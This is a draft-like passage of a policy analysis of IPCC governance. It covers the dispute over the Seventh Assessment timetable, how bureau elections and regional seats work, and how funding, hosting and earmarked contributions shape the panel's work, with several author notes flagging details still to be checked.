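Supporters of a slower timetable mainly argue that it is more inclusive. They say scientists in poorer countries need time to publish research before the cut-off dates. They also say small ministries have to review thousands of pages and would have to send delegates to three approval sessions within a few months. Saudi Arabia added that political deadlines shouldn't drive scientific work. Russia called Option 3 "ideal" and thought the risk of losing authors or relying on outdated research was minimal.

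These concerns are real, since the IPCC's survey found that lack of time was its contributors' most common barrier. The proposed schedule is also somewhat tight, allowing a little under three years from choosing the authors to the first report and a little over three years to the last. By most accounts, the original plan for the Sixth Assessment allowed about three years for the first report and three and a half for the last. (That plan needs checking in the IPCC's records.) Option 2 comes closest to that pace. Option 3 would allow nearly four years for the last report, more than the previous authors expected.

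The other side suspects that some of this is stalling. Bart van den Hurk, who co-chairs the working group on impacts, has said he suspects someone is slowing the process on purpose, according to Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027* (2026). *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, an observer's account from the Union of Concerned Scientists, judged that some countries had genuine concerns about capacity and that others seemed to want delay for its own sake.

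Motives are hard to prove, but the positions of other poor countries offer some evidence. The least developed countries have the smallest ministries and the fewest scientists, so a rushed schedule should hurt them most. Yet as a group they want the reports in time for the stocktake, and on 21 October they said they were disappointed that the session had ended without dates. Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist and vice-chair of the impacts group, told Hindustan Times that publishing at least the adaptation report before COP33 would serve the Global South, which is not his own government's position.

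The charge that oil exporters are protecting themselves doesn't fully explain the eight states' position. Kenya isn't a major oil exporter. And a state that wanted only to avoid pressure to cut emissions could have settled for Option 2, which delays the mitigation report past COP33 but leaves the adaptation report on time. The eight states preferred to delay both reports. Their concern about workload may have been sincere, or they may have asked for more than they expected to get.

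How each camp responded to a proposal to fund wider participation would help to distinguish between the two explanations. UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, relaying reporting by Climate Home News, says that delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter. The panel didn't adopt the proposal because it had agreed on neither a budget nor a schedule. The argument about inclusion would look much weaker if the slow camp rejected a fast timetable that came with paid delegates, research help and reviews that didn't overlap. If the fast camp refused to pay for these things, its own talk of inclusion would look fairly unconvincing.

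### From Addis Ababa to Singapore

The deadlock has itself been bad for inclusion. The timetable wasn't on the provisional agenda in Bangkok, so some countries with little money stayed away and others came without a mandate to negotiate it. Saudi Arabia, India, Kenya and others had it added to the agenda on the first day. In Addis Ababa, the contact group began only on the second day, and the session ran past its scheduled end. Delegates from small islands and developing countries had to leave for their flights before there was any agreement.

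Skea suspended the session on the evening of 16 October. He called the outcome a "profound disappointment", Carbon Brief reports. The panel had not agreed on its budget either. Saudi Arabia had warned in Bangkok that putting off the timetable could lead to this. In Addis Ababa, India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget until the work plan was settled, and linking the two gave a small group of states leverage over the whole panel.

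Outsiders can follow all this mainly because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the speakers, while the IPCC's own draft minutes don't. In Bangkok, Germany and France wanted the minutes to name them too, but India replied that numbers for and against don't matter in a body that works by consensus. The panel put off approving the minutes of three sessions. A government that blocks a decision therefore faces milder political consequences than it would if the official record named it.

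The authors kept working, and nearly 120 of the 664 signed an open letter promising to continue. They pointed out that an assessment can't inform decisions that governments have already made. At the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November, Russia, India, China and Saudi Arabia again asked for publication in 2029, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *À la Cop 31, les efforts climatique plient face au lobby* (2026). The conference ended without settling any questions about the IPCC.

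The session resumed online from 1 to 3 December. In a statement on 4 December, which Øvrebø summarises, the IPCC announced that governments had agreed on a budget for 2027, so work on all the planned reports can continue. Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea found the mood encouraging, but he had said that publishing all three reports in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. Either that deadline was partly a negotiating tactic, or the delay is already making Options 1 and 4 less feasible.

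Governments have spent six sessions fighting over the date of the IPCC's report, which suggests that both the states that want it early and those that want it late expect it to matter in 2028. Ownership gives reluctant governments a stake in the report, but it also lets them hold it back. No state could hold back the UN AI panel's first report.

### How far the cases support a causal claim

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of government ownership. Assessments of climate, biodiversity and farming threaten different industries, and governments in 1995 had much less experience with environmental treaties than governments in 2019. Governments also tend to take ownership of a panel when they already expect to negotiate on its subject, and the coming negotiations give them a reason to read its reports regardless of who owns it. Some of the IPCC's acceptance therefore probably comes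 from the climate talks rather than from government ownership.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, governments ask for a scientific assessment at least every four years. By most accounts, scientists write and finalise the assessment, including its summary, without line-by-line government approval, and the parties have repeatedly tightened the treaty in response. This account of the procedure still needs checking against the protocol and the assessments. If it is right, a panel can reach the fourth step when governments commission the work but leave the text to the scientists. However, acting on ozone was far cheaper than acting on fossil fuels, because the industry was small and had substitutes to sell.

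Leadership was partly constant across these cases. The chemist Robert Watson reportedly chaired the Global Biodiversity Assessment, co-chaired the board of the Millennium Assessment, directed IAASTD, and at different times chaired both the IPCC and IPBES. (His roles need checking.) Governments received these assessments very differently, so his skill or standing can't explain much of the difference. Government ownership might explain it, but so might the treaties and permanent staff behind the IPCC and IPBES.

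The evidence is strongest for the middle two steps. Governments that have approved a summary find it awkward to attack its contents later, and they can cite it against each other. There is little evidence that ownership makes governments act, and the American exit and the Bangkok attendance figures suggest it doesn't even guarantee that they take part.

A researcher could test the claim about citation more directly by comparing the governments that regularly attend the IPCC with the many that seldom do, since both groups own it equally. The test would measure how often each group cited the Sixth Assessment in its submissions to the first stocktake, and how often it cited UN climate reports that no government had approved. The second measure is needed because governments that attend probably cite all kinds of science more often. If taking part creates acceptance, they should also favour the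 IPCC's reports over the unapproved ones by a wider margin than the other governments do.

Much of the damage in the timetable dispute comes from the consensus rule, which a panel could change without giving up government ownership. IAASTD let governments record reservations and carried on. Under its principles, the IPCC seeks consensus where possible, and by most accounts procedural questions that can't be settled that way fall under the World Meteorological Organization's regulations, which allow votes. The wording of the principles needs checking, as does whether a timetable counts as procedural. The governments that want the faster timetable might well win such a vote, but India and Saudi Arabia would then have to approve, line by line, three reports written to a schedule they had voted against.

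## How chairs and bureaus are elected, and what elections decide

Governments elected Jim Skea as chair of the IPCC in July 2023. He had a reputation for keeping to deadlines, and according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023), many delegates wanted the next assessment to proceed quickly. More than three years later, governments still hadn't agreed on its timetable.

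The winners of these elections choose the authors and chair the sessions at which governments approve the text, but they don't control the panel. Governments compete hard for the posts.

### From nomination to ballot

The IPCC (2023) sets out its election rules in Appendix C to its governing principles. An election goes roughly like this:

1. At least six months ahead, the panel's secretary invites governments to nominate candidates. Nobody else can nominate. Governments can also add names from the floor during the session.
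2. One committee checks each candidate's conflict-of-interest form. Another, with two members from each region of the world, draws up the list for each post.
3. Each delegation casts one vote in a secret ballot.
4. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. If nobody gets that many, the top two go to a run-off, along with anyone who tied for second place. If a tie survives another ballot, the panel draws lots.
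5. The panel fills the posts in order, starting with the chair, then the three vice-chairs, the co-chairs of the working groups and finally the working groups' vice-chairs.
6. Once a region has its full number of seats, its remaining candidates come off the list.

The chair, the panel's vice-chairs and the co-chairs normally serve one term, which lasts a whole assessment cycle. The panel can let any of them stand for a second term in the same post. The working groups' vice-chairs can serve two terms in a row without special permission. The limit applies to each office separately, so people can move to a higher one. Skea, for example, had co-chaired the mitigation group before he became chair.

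Nomination rules are stricter for leaders than for authors. When the US State Department nominated no authors in 2025, American universities could nominate them instead, but no university can nominate a chair. A scientist whose government opposes her candidacy could try to stand for another country, but under the rules governments should not nominate a foreigner without her own government's consent.

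The election process is more open than the selection of authors in one way. The IPCC's *Record of nominations received* (2023) shows which government nominated each candidate and which ministry submitted the name. For example, Algeria's foreign ministry nominated Noureddine Yassaa, who became a vice-chair of the mitigation group. The IPCC publishes nothing similar about its authors.

Voting in person is a burden for small countries. For its 2023 session, the IPCC required at least 98 of its 195 members to be present and allowed no proxy votes (IPCC, 2023). A government that can't afford to send anyone may name an honorary consul in the host city as its delegate. The consul can then vote, but may know nothing about the candidates beyond what the ministry has said.

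### Regional seats

The bureau has 34 members. The chair doesn't count towards any region, and the rules divide the other 33 seats as follows:

| Region | Member states | Seats | States per seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Asia | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| South America | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | 5.5 |
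| Europe | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |

The regions are those of the World Meteorological Organization, which puts Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria in Europe. Africa has the fewest seats per state and South America the most, even though the panel raised Africa's share from five seats to seven in 2015. Asia's share rose from five to six in the same year, but it still has by far the fewest seats per person, since China and India share those six seats with 30 other countries.

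The chair doesn't count toward a region's seats, so in 2023 Europe could have a British chair and still fill all eight of its seats.

The three vice-chairs must come from different regions and include at least one person from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each working group needs a co-chair from a developing country and at least one co-chair from a country ready to host the group's support staff.

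### How Debra Roberts lost a seat to someone with fewer votes

The order of the ballots matters a lot. In the 2023 vote for the three vice-chairs, for example, the panel held one ballot for a developing-country seat and one for a developed-country seat, then let the losing candidates compete for the third.

Five people stood in the first ballot. Ladislaus Chang'a of Tanzania got 77 of the 156 valid votes, two short of a majority. Debra Roberts of South Africa came second with 28 and Ramón Pichs-Madruga of Cuba third with 27. Chang'a then beat Roberts in the run-off by 111 to 42. In the developed-country ballot, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz of Hungary beat Hans-Otto Pörtner of Germany by 94 to 59, after Mark Howden of Australia dropped out in the first round.

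Six losing candidates remained for the third seat. Africa and Europe now each had a vice-chair, so four of the six could not stand: Roberts and the candidate from Eswatini for Africa, and Pörtner and a Russian candidate for Europe. That left Pichs-Madruga and Howden, and Pichs-Madruga won by 91 to 60. He had finished one vote behind Roberts that afternoon and became a vice-chair because his region had not yet won a position.

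The rule spread the posts around, as intended. It also gives governments a reason to consider which rivals a result would eliminate, as well as who would be good at the job. A country whose candidate is weak in an open contest may gain by helping someone else from a strong rival's region win an earlier vote.

Candidates who lose one ballot can stand for another seat in a later one. Howden lost four ballots and won the fifth, for the last vice-chair's seat in the impacts group. Jan Fuglestvedt of Norway lost a vote for a seat in the physical science group and later won one in the mitigation group. Both may have broad expertise, but which seats they won evidently depended on which were still vacant.

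By the time of the votes for the impacts group, dividing the seats among regions had become almost unmanageable. South America wanted two seats in the impacts group and none in the mitigation group, while Europe wanted two in each. The secretary proposed adding a ninth vice-chair to the impacts group. The United States objected, and Argentina eventually suggested a sequence of three ballots that everyone could accept.

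### What the winners control

The bureau's most important power is choosing authors. Within each working group the co-chairs probably have the most influence, because they tend to propose the teams. The chair of the whole panel has much less to do with these choices. By most accounts he leads the team that writes the synthesis report. (This needs checking in Appendix A to the IPCC's principles.)

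According to Hughes, the bureau also shapes the panel's business by meeting before each plenary and advising governments on their decisions. In 2011 the IPCC added an executive committee, which includes the chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs and can act between sessions. Governments can overrule both the bureau and the committee, as the dispute over the timetable shows.

Bureau members chair the sessions that approve the summaries. Whoever is chairing decides how long to let an argument run and when to send it to a smaller group. That takes patience and the ability to judge which objections are serious, qualities that a publication list doesn't show. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits Skea with getting the 2022 mitigation report and the special report on 1.5°C through approval in difficult circumstances.

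Leaders also speak for the panel in public and at the climate talks. Governments argue over every line of a summary, but they don't vet a chair's interviews in the same way, so a chair can make a report sound more or less urgent without changing its text. Chairs have got into the most trouble over these public remarks.

A seat also helps the winner's government, which learns from bureau meetings how the process works and what is coming. Seven of the ten countries that Hughes found speaking most often in Busan in 2010 had a member on the bureau. The bureau had 31 members, so at most about one country in six could have had one. Some of this overlap is surely because active countries are better at winning elections, but a government that hears about a problem early will also have more to say when the problem reaches the plenary.

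### Watson, Pachauri and the ExxonMobil memorandum

Until 2002 the IPCC had never needed a vote to choose its chair. That year the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson wanted a second term, and Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, stood against him. By most accounts Pachauri won with 76 votes to Watson's 49, and a third candidate, José Goldemberg of Brazil, got 7. (The counts need checking in the record of the session, which met in Geneva in April.)

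Hughes gives the two most commonly cited explanations. One is that the Bush administration opposed Watson because he had advocated action on climate change. The other is that it was a developing country's turn, after two chairs from developed countries had led the first three assessments. Bolin, the first of those chairs, discusses the second explanation in his history of the panel.

The first explanation owes much of its fame to a memorandum. By most accounts, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent it to the White House in February 2001, a few weeks after President Bush took office. It asked whether the United States could have Watson replaced. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, obtained it under freedom of information law and released it shortly before the vote. The administration backed Pachauri. (All of this needs checking against the memorandum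 and news reports from the time.)

If that account is right, the company asked for Watson's removal and later got it. The claim that its request made a difference is only an allegation. The administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, within weeks of taking office, so it probably would have opposed Watson without the company's request.

American opposition also wasn't enough by itself, because the United States had only one vote. On the reported figures, Pachauri could have lost nine of his votes and still had a first-round majority, so American lobbying secured that majority only if it won over at least ten governments. It might have done so, especially among oil exporters, but they may have needed no persuading, and many developing countries had a good reason of their own to vote for an Indian. These explanations are compatible, since a majority is likely to include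 governments with different motives.

Governments adopted the IPCC's present election rules in 2006. In 2004, a group was still revising a draft that covered such basic matters as how to nominate a chair and how long the chair should serve (IPCC, 2004).

There is better evidence of lobbying in a later election. Hughes mentions diplomatic cables, which WikiLeaks released in 2010, that revealed manoeuvring over bureau posts. The cables reportedly show that American diplomats worked to stop an Iranian scientist from becoming co-chair of the impacts group alongside an American in the 2008 election. An Argentine got the post. The cables still need checking. If they confirm this account, it would be a clear case of a government objecting to a candidate's nationality, but they would show only what the diplomats tried to do, not why other states voted as they did.

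### The elections of 2015 and 2023

Pachauri resigned in early 2015, and Ismail El Gizouli of Sudan served as acting chair until the election that October in Dubrovnik, IISD (2015) reports. Six people stood. The Guardian Nigeria's *IPCC elects Lee as chair* lists them with the governments that nominated them:

- Ogunlade Davidson (Sierra Leone)
- Chris Field (United States)
- Hoesung Lee (South Korea)
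- Nebojsa Nakicenovic (Austria and Montenegro)
- Thomas Stocker (Switzerland)
- Jean-Pascal van Ypersele (Belgium)

The Croatian government hosted an informal session for candidates to present themselves to delegates, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–8 October 2015* (2015). Lee, an economist, then beat van Ypersele in a run-off by 78 votes to 56, the IPCC (2015) announced. By most accounts, both finalists were already vice-chairs of the panel, while Field and Stocker, who were eliminated in the first round, had each just co-chaired a working group. This might mean that governments preferred people they knew from the plenary to people who had run an assessment, though this is only one election.

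In 2023 four people ran for IPCC chair, including the first women to do so. The first ballot gave Skea 64 votes, Thelma Krug of Brazil 50, van Ypersele 24 and Roberts 19. Skea needed 79 to win. In the run-off he beat Krug by 90 to 69, figures the IPCC also gave that day. He gained 26 votes and she gained 19, so the supporters of the two eliminated candidates seem to have divided fairly evenly.

Roberts's result is the most surprising. She would have been the first woman and the first African to chair the panel, and Daily Maverick's *UK professor Jim Skea elected chair of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023) reports that she had the backing of the African Union and South Africa's president. Africa has 54 members in the IPCC, but she got only 19 votes in total. Some African delegations may have been absent, but many probably voted for someone else, and because the ballot was secret,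 no one can find out which ones did.

### Answerable to all states?

People who favour elections argue that they make leaders answerable to every member. Tuvalu has the same vote as the United States, and a chair chosen by most governments has more authority to ask them to compromise than one picked by a UN official. This argument is reasonable about legitimacy but weaker about accountability, because voters usually hold a leader to account by refusing to re-elect him, and most IPCC chairs will now face only one election. Watson's defeat is the clearest case of governments using that power, and critics regard it as the system's worst moment. The working groups' vice-chairs can stand again freely, so they have more reason to worry about what governments think of them.

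Equal voting also depends on which delegations are still present. In 2023 the panel held over 45 rounds of voting on paper, many of which took an hour or more, and finished at 12:55 on a Saturday morning. The number of valid votes fell from 157 on the first ballot to 81 on the last. Many of the delegations that left early to catch flights came from developing countries. The last few ballots, for seats on the task force on emissions inventories, had fewer valid votes than the 98 members the panel needs for a quorum. The rule requires a majority to be present "at the Session", which the panel evidently took to mean the whole week. Electronic voting would fix most of these problems at very little cost.

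Critics say that elections reward diplomatic weight and vote trading over scientific standing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin partly supports this, reporting that votes sometimes reflect alliances and rivalries unrelated to the candidates, and that the secret ballot lets governments break promises to each other. But the 2023 results show that powerful countries do not always win. Malaysia's candidate beat India's by 89 to 61 to co-chair the mitigation group. Hungary's candidate beat Germany's, and Tanzania's beat South Africa's. Russia's candidate for the bureau lost every ballot he entered, and so did Ukraine's.

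Uncontested posts deserve more suspicion. The American co-chair of the mitigation group, and the Indian and Saudi vice-chairs of the impacts and mitigation groups, all won by acclamation. They may have been such obvious choices that nobody wanted to oppose them, but a seat can also go uncontested because of a bargain, and no one has to record its terms. In at least one public bargain, Luxembourg, speaking for Europe, offered to withdraw the region's candidates for a physical science seat so that a scientist from Nepal could have it, and warned that Europe would compete if anyone else did.

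The complaint about scientific standing is harder to judge, because nobody has compared the records of winners and losers. The four candidates in 2023 were all highly experienced. A chair also needs to manage governments, so choosing the better diplomat from a strong list may be sensible. Elections have clearly done badly at producing women leaders. Women made up 38% of the candidates governments nominated in advance and won three of the top 12 posts, one fewer than in the previous cycle.

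### IPBES, and panels that choose their own chairs

IPBES divides the work between two elected bodies. Its bureau mostly handles administration, and its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel looks after the science, including the choice of authors. The IPCC's bureau does both jobs. IPBES's *Guidance document on the nomination and selection process* (2012) covered both bodies before the platform's first plenary, which elected their members. By most accounts the bureau has ten members and, like the expert panel, gives each of the UN's five regions an equal share. Governments nominate the candidates, members serve for three years and can serve twice, and the post of chair rotates between regions. (These details need checking in the IPBES rules of procedure.)

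If this is right, IPBES avoids some of the calculation involved in IPCC elections. The division of labour probably matters more, because a government that wins the IPBES chair for its candidate gains less influence over authors than one that wins an IPCC co-chair's post. But rotation can rule out the best candidate if she comes from the wrong region that year.

Members of the UN's AI panel elect its leaders. They chose Bengio and Ressa, and states had no direct vote. Experts have a strong reason to pick a competent chair because they will work under that person, and they are likely to know more about the candidates than a newly arrived government delegate. But the panel's 40 members come from overlapping fields and may favour whoever is most famous in them. If the chair handles governments badly, governments can also blame the panel more easily because they did not choose the chair.

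### Did the reports change?

In 2002, some feared that removing Watson would weaken the next assessment. Al Gore, the former American vice-president, reportedly attacked Pachauri in a newspaper article as the candidate of people who wanted delay. (The article needs checking.) The 2007 report is therefore a rough test of whether the assessment was weakened.

Anyone who had backed Pachauri in the hope of a quieter IPCC must have been disappointed. The panel's 2007 report was blunter than the one before. In 2001 the IPCC had judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming, meaning a chance of at least two in three. In 2007 it judged this "very likely", meaning at least nine in ten, and called the warming itself "unequivocal". Pachauri became an outspoken advocate of cutting emissions, and later that year the panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Gore.

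This counts against the simple theory that whoever wins the chair gets the report they want. It doesn't show that the election had no effect. The evidence had grown stronger in those six years, and the report might have been blunter still under Watson. The chair also had little control over the sentence in question, which came from the physical science group. By most accounts one of that group's two co-chairs was Susan Solomon, an American government scientist. So the administration that opposed Watson supplied one of the people who led the work on the stronger finding. (Her role needs checking in the report.)

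A better test would look at the co-chairs, because they have more say in choosing authors. If elections affect content, the winner's former co-authors and colleagues should get more places on the author teams than the runner-up's, after allowing for how many of each were nominated. The IPCC has published the vote counts and author lists, and publication databases show who has worked with whom, but researchers would again need the nomination records. Each cycle also has only a few contested co-chair elections, so researchers would have to combine several cycles to detect anything but a large effect.

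## Who hosts and pays, and what influence that gives

All 195 members of the IPCC can vote in its elections, but fewer than 30 gave it cash in 2024. Those that did might have influence beyond their vote. A government that supports a panel can threaten to stop paying or earmark its money for a named purpose. It can also house and employ the people who do the panel's daily work.

There is better evidence that backers affect which work gets done and who can afford to attend than that they use their power to soften findings. People usually worry about softened findings, but there seems to be no public evidence that this has happened at the IPCC.

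### A panel that lives on donations

The IPCC is cheap for its size, because its authors work unpaid. Its trust fund depends entirely on voluntary contributions, and most of the money brings delegates and scientists from developing countries and economies in transition to meetings. The IPCC (2025) budgets 4,000 Swiss francs (CHF) for each journey and pays for 120 journeys to a typical plenary. (A franc is worth somewhat more than a US dollar.)

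The secretariat proposed a budget of CHF 12.1 million for 2026. Of this, 4.8 million was for meetings of authors and other experts, 3.2 million for the secretariat, about 2 million for meetings of the plenary and bureau, and about 2 million for everything else. The panel usually spends much less than it budgets. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million out of a revised budget of 10.4 million.

The table shows the largest contributors to the general fund, in millions of francs. It covers the last year before the first Trump administration, the first year of that administration, and the two years before the second one.

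| | Total, 1989 to mid-2025 | 2016 | 2017 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 53.4 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| European Union | 12.6 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 3.15 | 0.04 |
| UN climate convention | 12.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Germany | 12.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| France | 11.3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Norway | 9.7 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| All contributors | 177.2 | 4.38 | 4.62 | 8.81 | 5.29 |

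News coverage tends to blame the United States for the panel's shortage of money, which the accounts support for 2025 but not for 2024. Contributions fell by CHF 3.5 million between 2023 and 2024, mostly because the EU gave 3.1 million less, while the American contribution rose slightly. The EU has often given large, irregular grants, so its smaller contribution may reflect timing more than a loss of interest. Contributions fell by another 1.5 million in 2025, to a preliminary 3.8 million. The United States had given about 1.4 million in 2024 and gave nothing in the first half of 2025, so its absence could account for nearly all of the second fall.

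The fund had CHF 17.8 million at the start of 2025 and 14.7 million a year later. For the Bangkok session in March 2026, the IPCC (2026) projected what would happen by the end of 2029 if contributions stayed at 3.8 million a year:

| | Spending, 2026–29 | Yearly income needed to match it | Fund at the end of 2029 on current income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | CHF 32.9m | CHF 8.2m | Empty by the end of 2028 |
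| Significant cuts | CHF 26.2m | CHF 6.6m | CHF 3.7m |
| Severe cuts | CHF 17.4m | CHF 4.4m | CHF 12.5m |

The panel could finish the current assessment on CHF 5.8 million a year without any cuts, by spending its savings down to a reserve of CHF 5 million. That reserve is meant to pay for closing the organisation in an orderly way, so little would be left to start the next assessment.

Soon after Bangkok, Skea expected the money to last except in the worst cases and said he had no "existential angst" about it, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. In mid-2026, however, the panel's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told delegates at the climate talks in Bonn that only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, the Pacific news agency PINA reports. The panel never expected to spend the whole budget, so the money received covers a somewhat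 larger share of projected spending. If governments had approved the secretariat's proposal unchanged, 19% would be about CHF 2.3 million, or roughly a quarter of that spending.

By October, Skea put contributions at CHF 3.5 million and warned that the panel might not complete the assessment, Hindustan Times reports. The authors also warned of a funding crunch in an open letter that autumn, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026).

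Øvrebø reports that the 2027 budget governments agreed in December ended the most urgent part of the crisis. But contributions to the fund are voluntary, so the budget authorises spending without guaranteeing income. The secretariat had forecast a 2027 budget of CHF 12.5 million and expected to spend about 9.8 million. (The amount governments agreed needs checking in the panel's decision.) If income stayed at 3.5 million and spending followed the projection, the fund would end 2027 with about 3 million, well below the reserve for closing down.

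The proposal to pay for two delegates from each developing country was ambitious. If the extra quarter that UA.News reports means a quarter of projected spending from 2027 to 2029, it comes to about CHF 6 million, more than the fund received in total in 2024.

### When the biggest donor stops paying

The United States has stopped paying before. It provided 45% of the trust fund's income in 2016 and nothing in 2017, the first year of the first Trump administration.

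The total that the panel recorded that year still rose slightly, because other donors gave more. Norway's contribution went from CHF 58,000 to 455,000, and Britain, Sweden and Switzerland also made large increases. Some of these sums were pledges for later years, so less cash arrived in 2017 than the total suggests. France then promised 4.7 million in 2018. By most accounts President Macron had said in late 2017 that Europe would replace the American money. (His promise needs checking in the speech.)

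The IPCC did not become noticeably more timid after losing its largest donor, the United States. In October 2018 it published its report on 1.5°C of warming, which the administration that had stopped the funding then declined to welcome. This is only one case, and the panel had savings and other willing donors, but it suggests that a donor has little influence left once it stops paying. A threat to stop might work better, though a private threat would not show up in the panel's accounts.

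Large donors also haven't had much success in the dispute over the Seventh Assessment's timetable. Norway has given CHF 9.7 million since 1989 and wants the reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, which wants later dates, has given CHF 16,500, all before 2010. Russia has given CHF 300,000 and China CHF 285,000. India, one of the most determined opponents of the faster schedule, isn't on the list of cash contributors. These countries may help in other ways, as China does by hosting staff and meetings. But they have held up the timetable because the panel works by consensus, which lets a state withhold its agreement even if it contributes no money.

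Withdrawing money has a clearer effect on who takes part. Under the severe cuts in the secretariat's projections, every meeting from 2027 would be online, and the panel would stop editing, translating and printing the new reports. Under the significant cuts, most author meetings would move online and only the summaries and glossaries would appear in five languages.

Richard Klein, a scientist who has worked with the IPCC since 1994, expects the funding shortage to put more pressure on volunteer authors and probably to reduce the number of experts from developing countries, according to *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*, a column in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia similarly argued that online participation can't replace negotiating in person, and that hybrid sessions favour countries that can afford to travel, according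 to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The panel pays travel costs only for participants from developing countries, so they lose funding when a rich country stops contributing.

### Money for a named purpose

Japan is the second-largest source of cash in the IPCC's history, but most of its money is not in the general accounts. Its contributions to those accounts total CHF 6.1 million since 1989. It has separately given about 41 million for the unit that supports the IPCC's task force on emissions inventories. The task force writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gases.

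This large-scale earmarking has given the task force steady support for decades, including in years when the general fund was short. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether it has also given Japan influence over the methods. A researcher could check whether the task force revised its methods more often for the emission sources that matter most to Japan than for equally important sources elsewhere.

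Other earmarks are much smaller. Norway gave about CHF 107,000 in 2021 towards a report on counting short-lived pollutants that affect the climate. A Canadian charity, the Trottier Family Foundation, has supported the service that distributes the panel's data. Canada paid for extra participants at a meeting on gender, diversity and inclusion. None of these sums could buy a conclusion, but they can determine whether an activity happens this year or later.

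Earmarked money can also replace general support without increasing the total. Australia contributed CHF 157,000 to the trust fund in 2024. In the first half of 2025, its only recorded contribution was CHF 96,000, all of it for a staff unit in Malaysia. Australia may have given more later that year, but if it didn't, funding for the unit replaced money that the panel could have used for anything.

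### The secretariat in Geneva

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) houses the IPCC's secretariat at its headquarters and pays the secretary who runs it. The UN Environment Programme pays the deputy secretary. China has lent the secretariat a junior member of staff. The IPCC's trust fund pays for most of the other posts.

The secretary, who runs the panel's meetings and correspondence, is on another organisation's payroll. This is less strange than it sounds, because the WMO and the UN Environment Programme founded the panel. Abdalah Mokssit had been secretary since 2016 and was about to retire when the panel met in Bangkok. By most accounts the head of the WMO appoints the secretary in consultation with the UN Environment Programme. (The procedure and the name of Mokssit's successor need checking with the secretariat.) There is no good evidence that the WMO has used the post to affect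 a report. But an agency of weather services might well prefer a secretary from its own field, and Mokssit is a meteorologist.

The host's influence over costs is easier to document. In the 2026 budget, the WMO charged the trust fund CHF 300,000 for administrative support it had previously provided free. Charges for computing, utilities and other administration would bring the fund's payments to the WMO to CHF 600,000 a year. In the recent years when the WMO contributed cash, it gave CHF 125,000 or 250,000. It still provides offices and the secretary's salary, so it may well contribute more than it charges. But the panel can't easily look for a cheaper host. The secretariat's projections keep the CHF 300,000 administrative charge at every level of cuts, including the one that abolishes translation.

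### Katherine Calvin's cancelled trip

Technical support units are closer to the science than the secretariat is. They compile the nominations from which a bureau picks authors, organise the chapter teams' meetings, and track drafts and review comments. Their staff can affect a report through many small decisions, such as which names to suggest when a team has no one from a particular region or discipline.

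The co-chairs' countries usually pay for a working group's units. The IPCC lists China and France as hosts for the group on physical science, the Netherlands and Singapore for the group on impacts, and Malaysia and the United States for the group on mitigation. Japan and Pakistan host units for the task force on inventories.

Governments had elected Katherine Calvin, then chief scientist of the US space agency NASA, as one of the mitigation group's two co-chairs in 2023. In February 2025 she was due to help lead discussions in Hangzhou on the outline of the next report. Days before the meeting, the Trump administration refused to let US officials attend, told her to stop work, and cut the funding for a technical support contract, Telegraph India reports. She cancelled the trip. By most accounts NASA abolished her office the following month and she lost her job there, but she remained co-chair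 of the working group. (Both details need checking with NASA and the IPCC.)

Calvin's case is the best evidence that hosting gives a government power. Although the United States could not have removed her from her elected post without other governments' help, it could stop her from doing the job because it employed her and paid her staff. No other member state had a say in this, and the panel had no procedure to prevent it.

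Other countries filled at least part of the gap. Germany appears among the hosts of support for the mitigation group in the first half of 2025, though the IPCC's list still includes the United States and gives no dates. The 2025 budget also gained a line of about CHF 905,000 for the Malaysian unit, from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States itself. Some of this money dated from 2023 and 2024, so it was not all a response to the American cut. (The IPCC's working group pages should give the German unit's location and starting date.)

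The mitigation group then kept up fairly well with the other two. All three had chosen their authors by August 2025 and held their first author meeting together that December. By October 2026, the other two groups were preparing to send out first drafts for review, while the mitigation group was still finishing its own. This gap may have nothing to do with the lost staff, since every proposed timetable puts the mitigation report last.

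The American government interrupted a panel's work for some weeks or months. This doesn't seem to have changed what the mitigation report will contain, though nobody can check until the report exists. A host could have more influence over the content, and less visibly, by keeping the support unit open and choosing its staff. Researchers have paid much less attention to support unit staff than to authors. The bureau included the terms of reference for support units among 12 topics it put forward for the panel's planned review of its rules in Bangkok, but governments postponed the review.

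### Bonn and the newer panels

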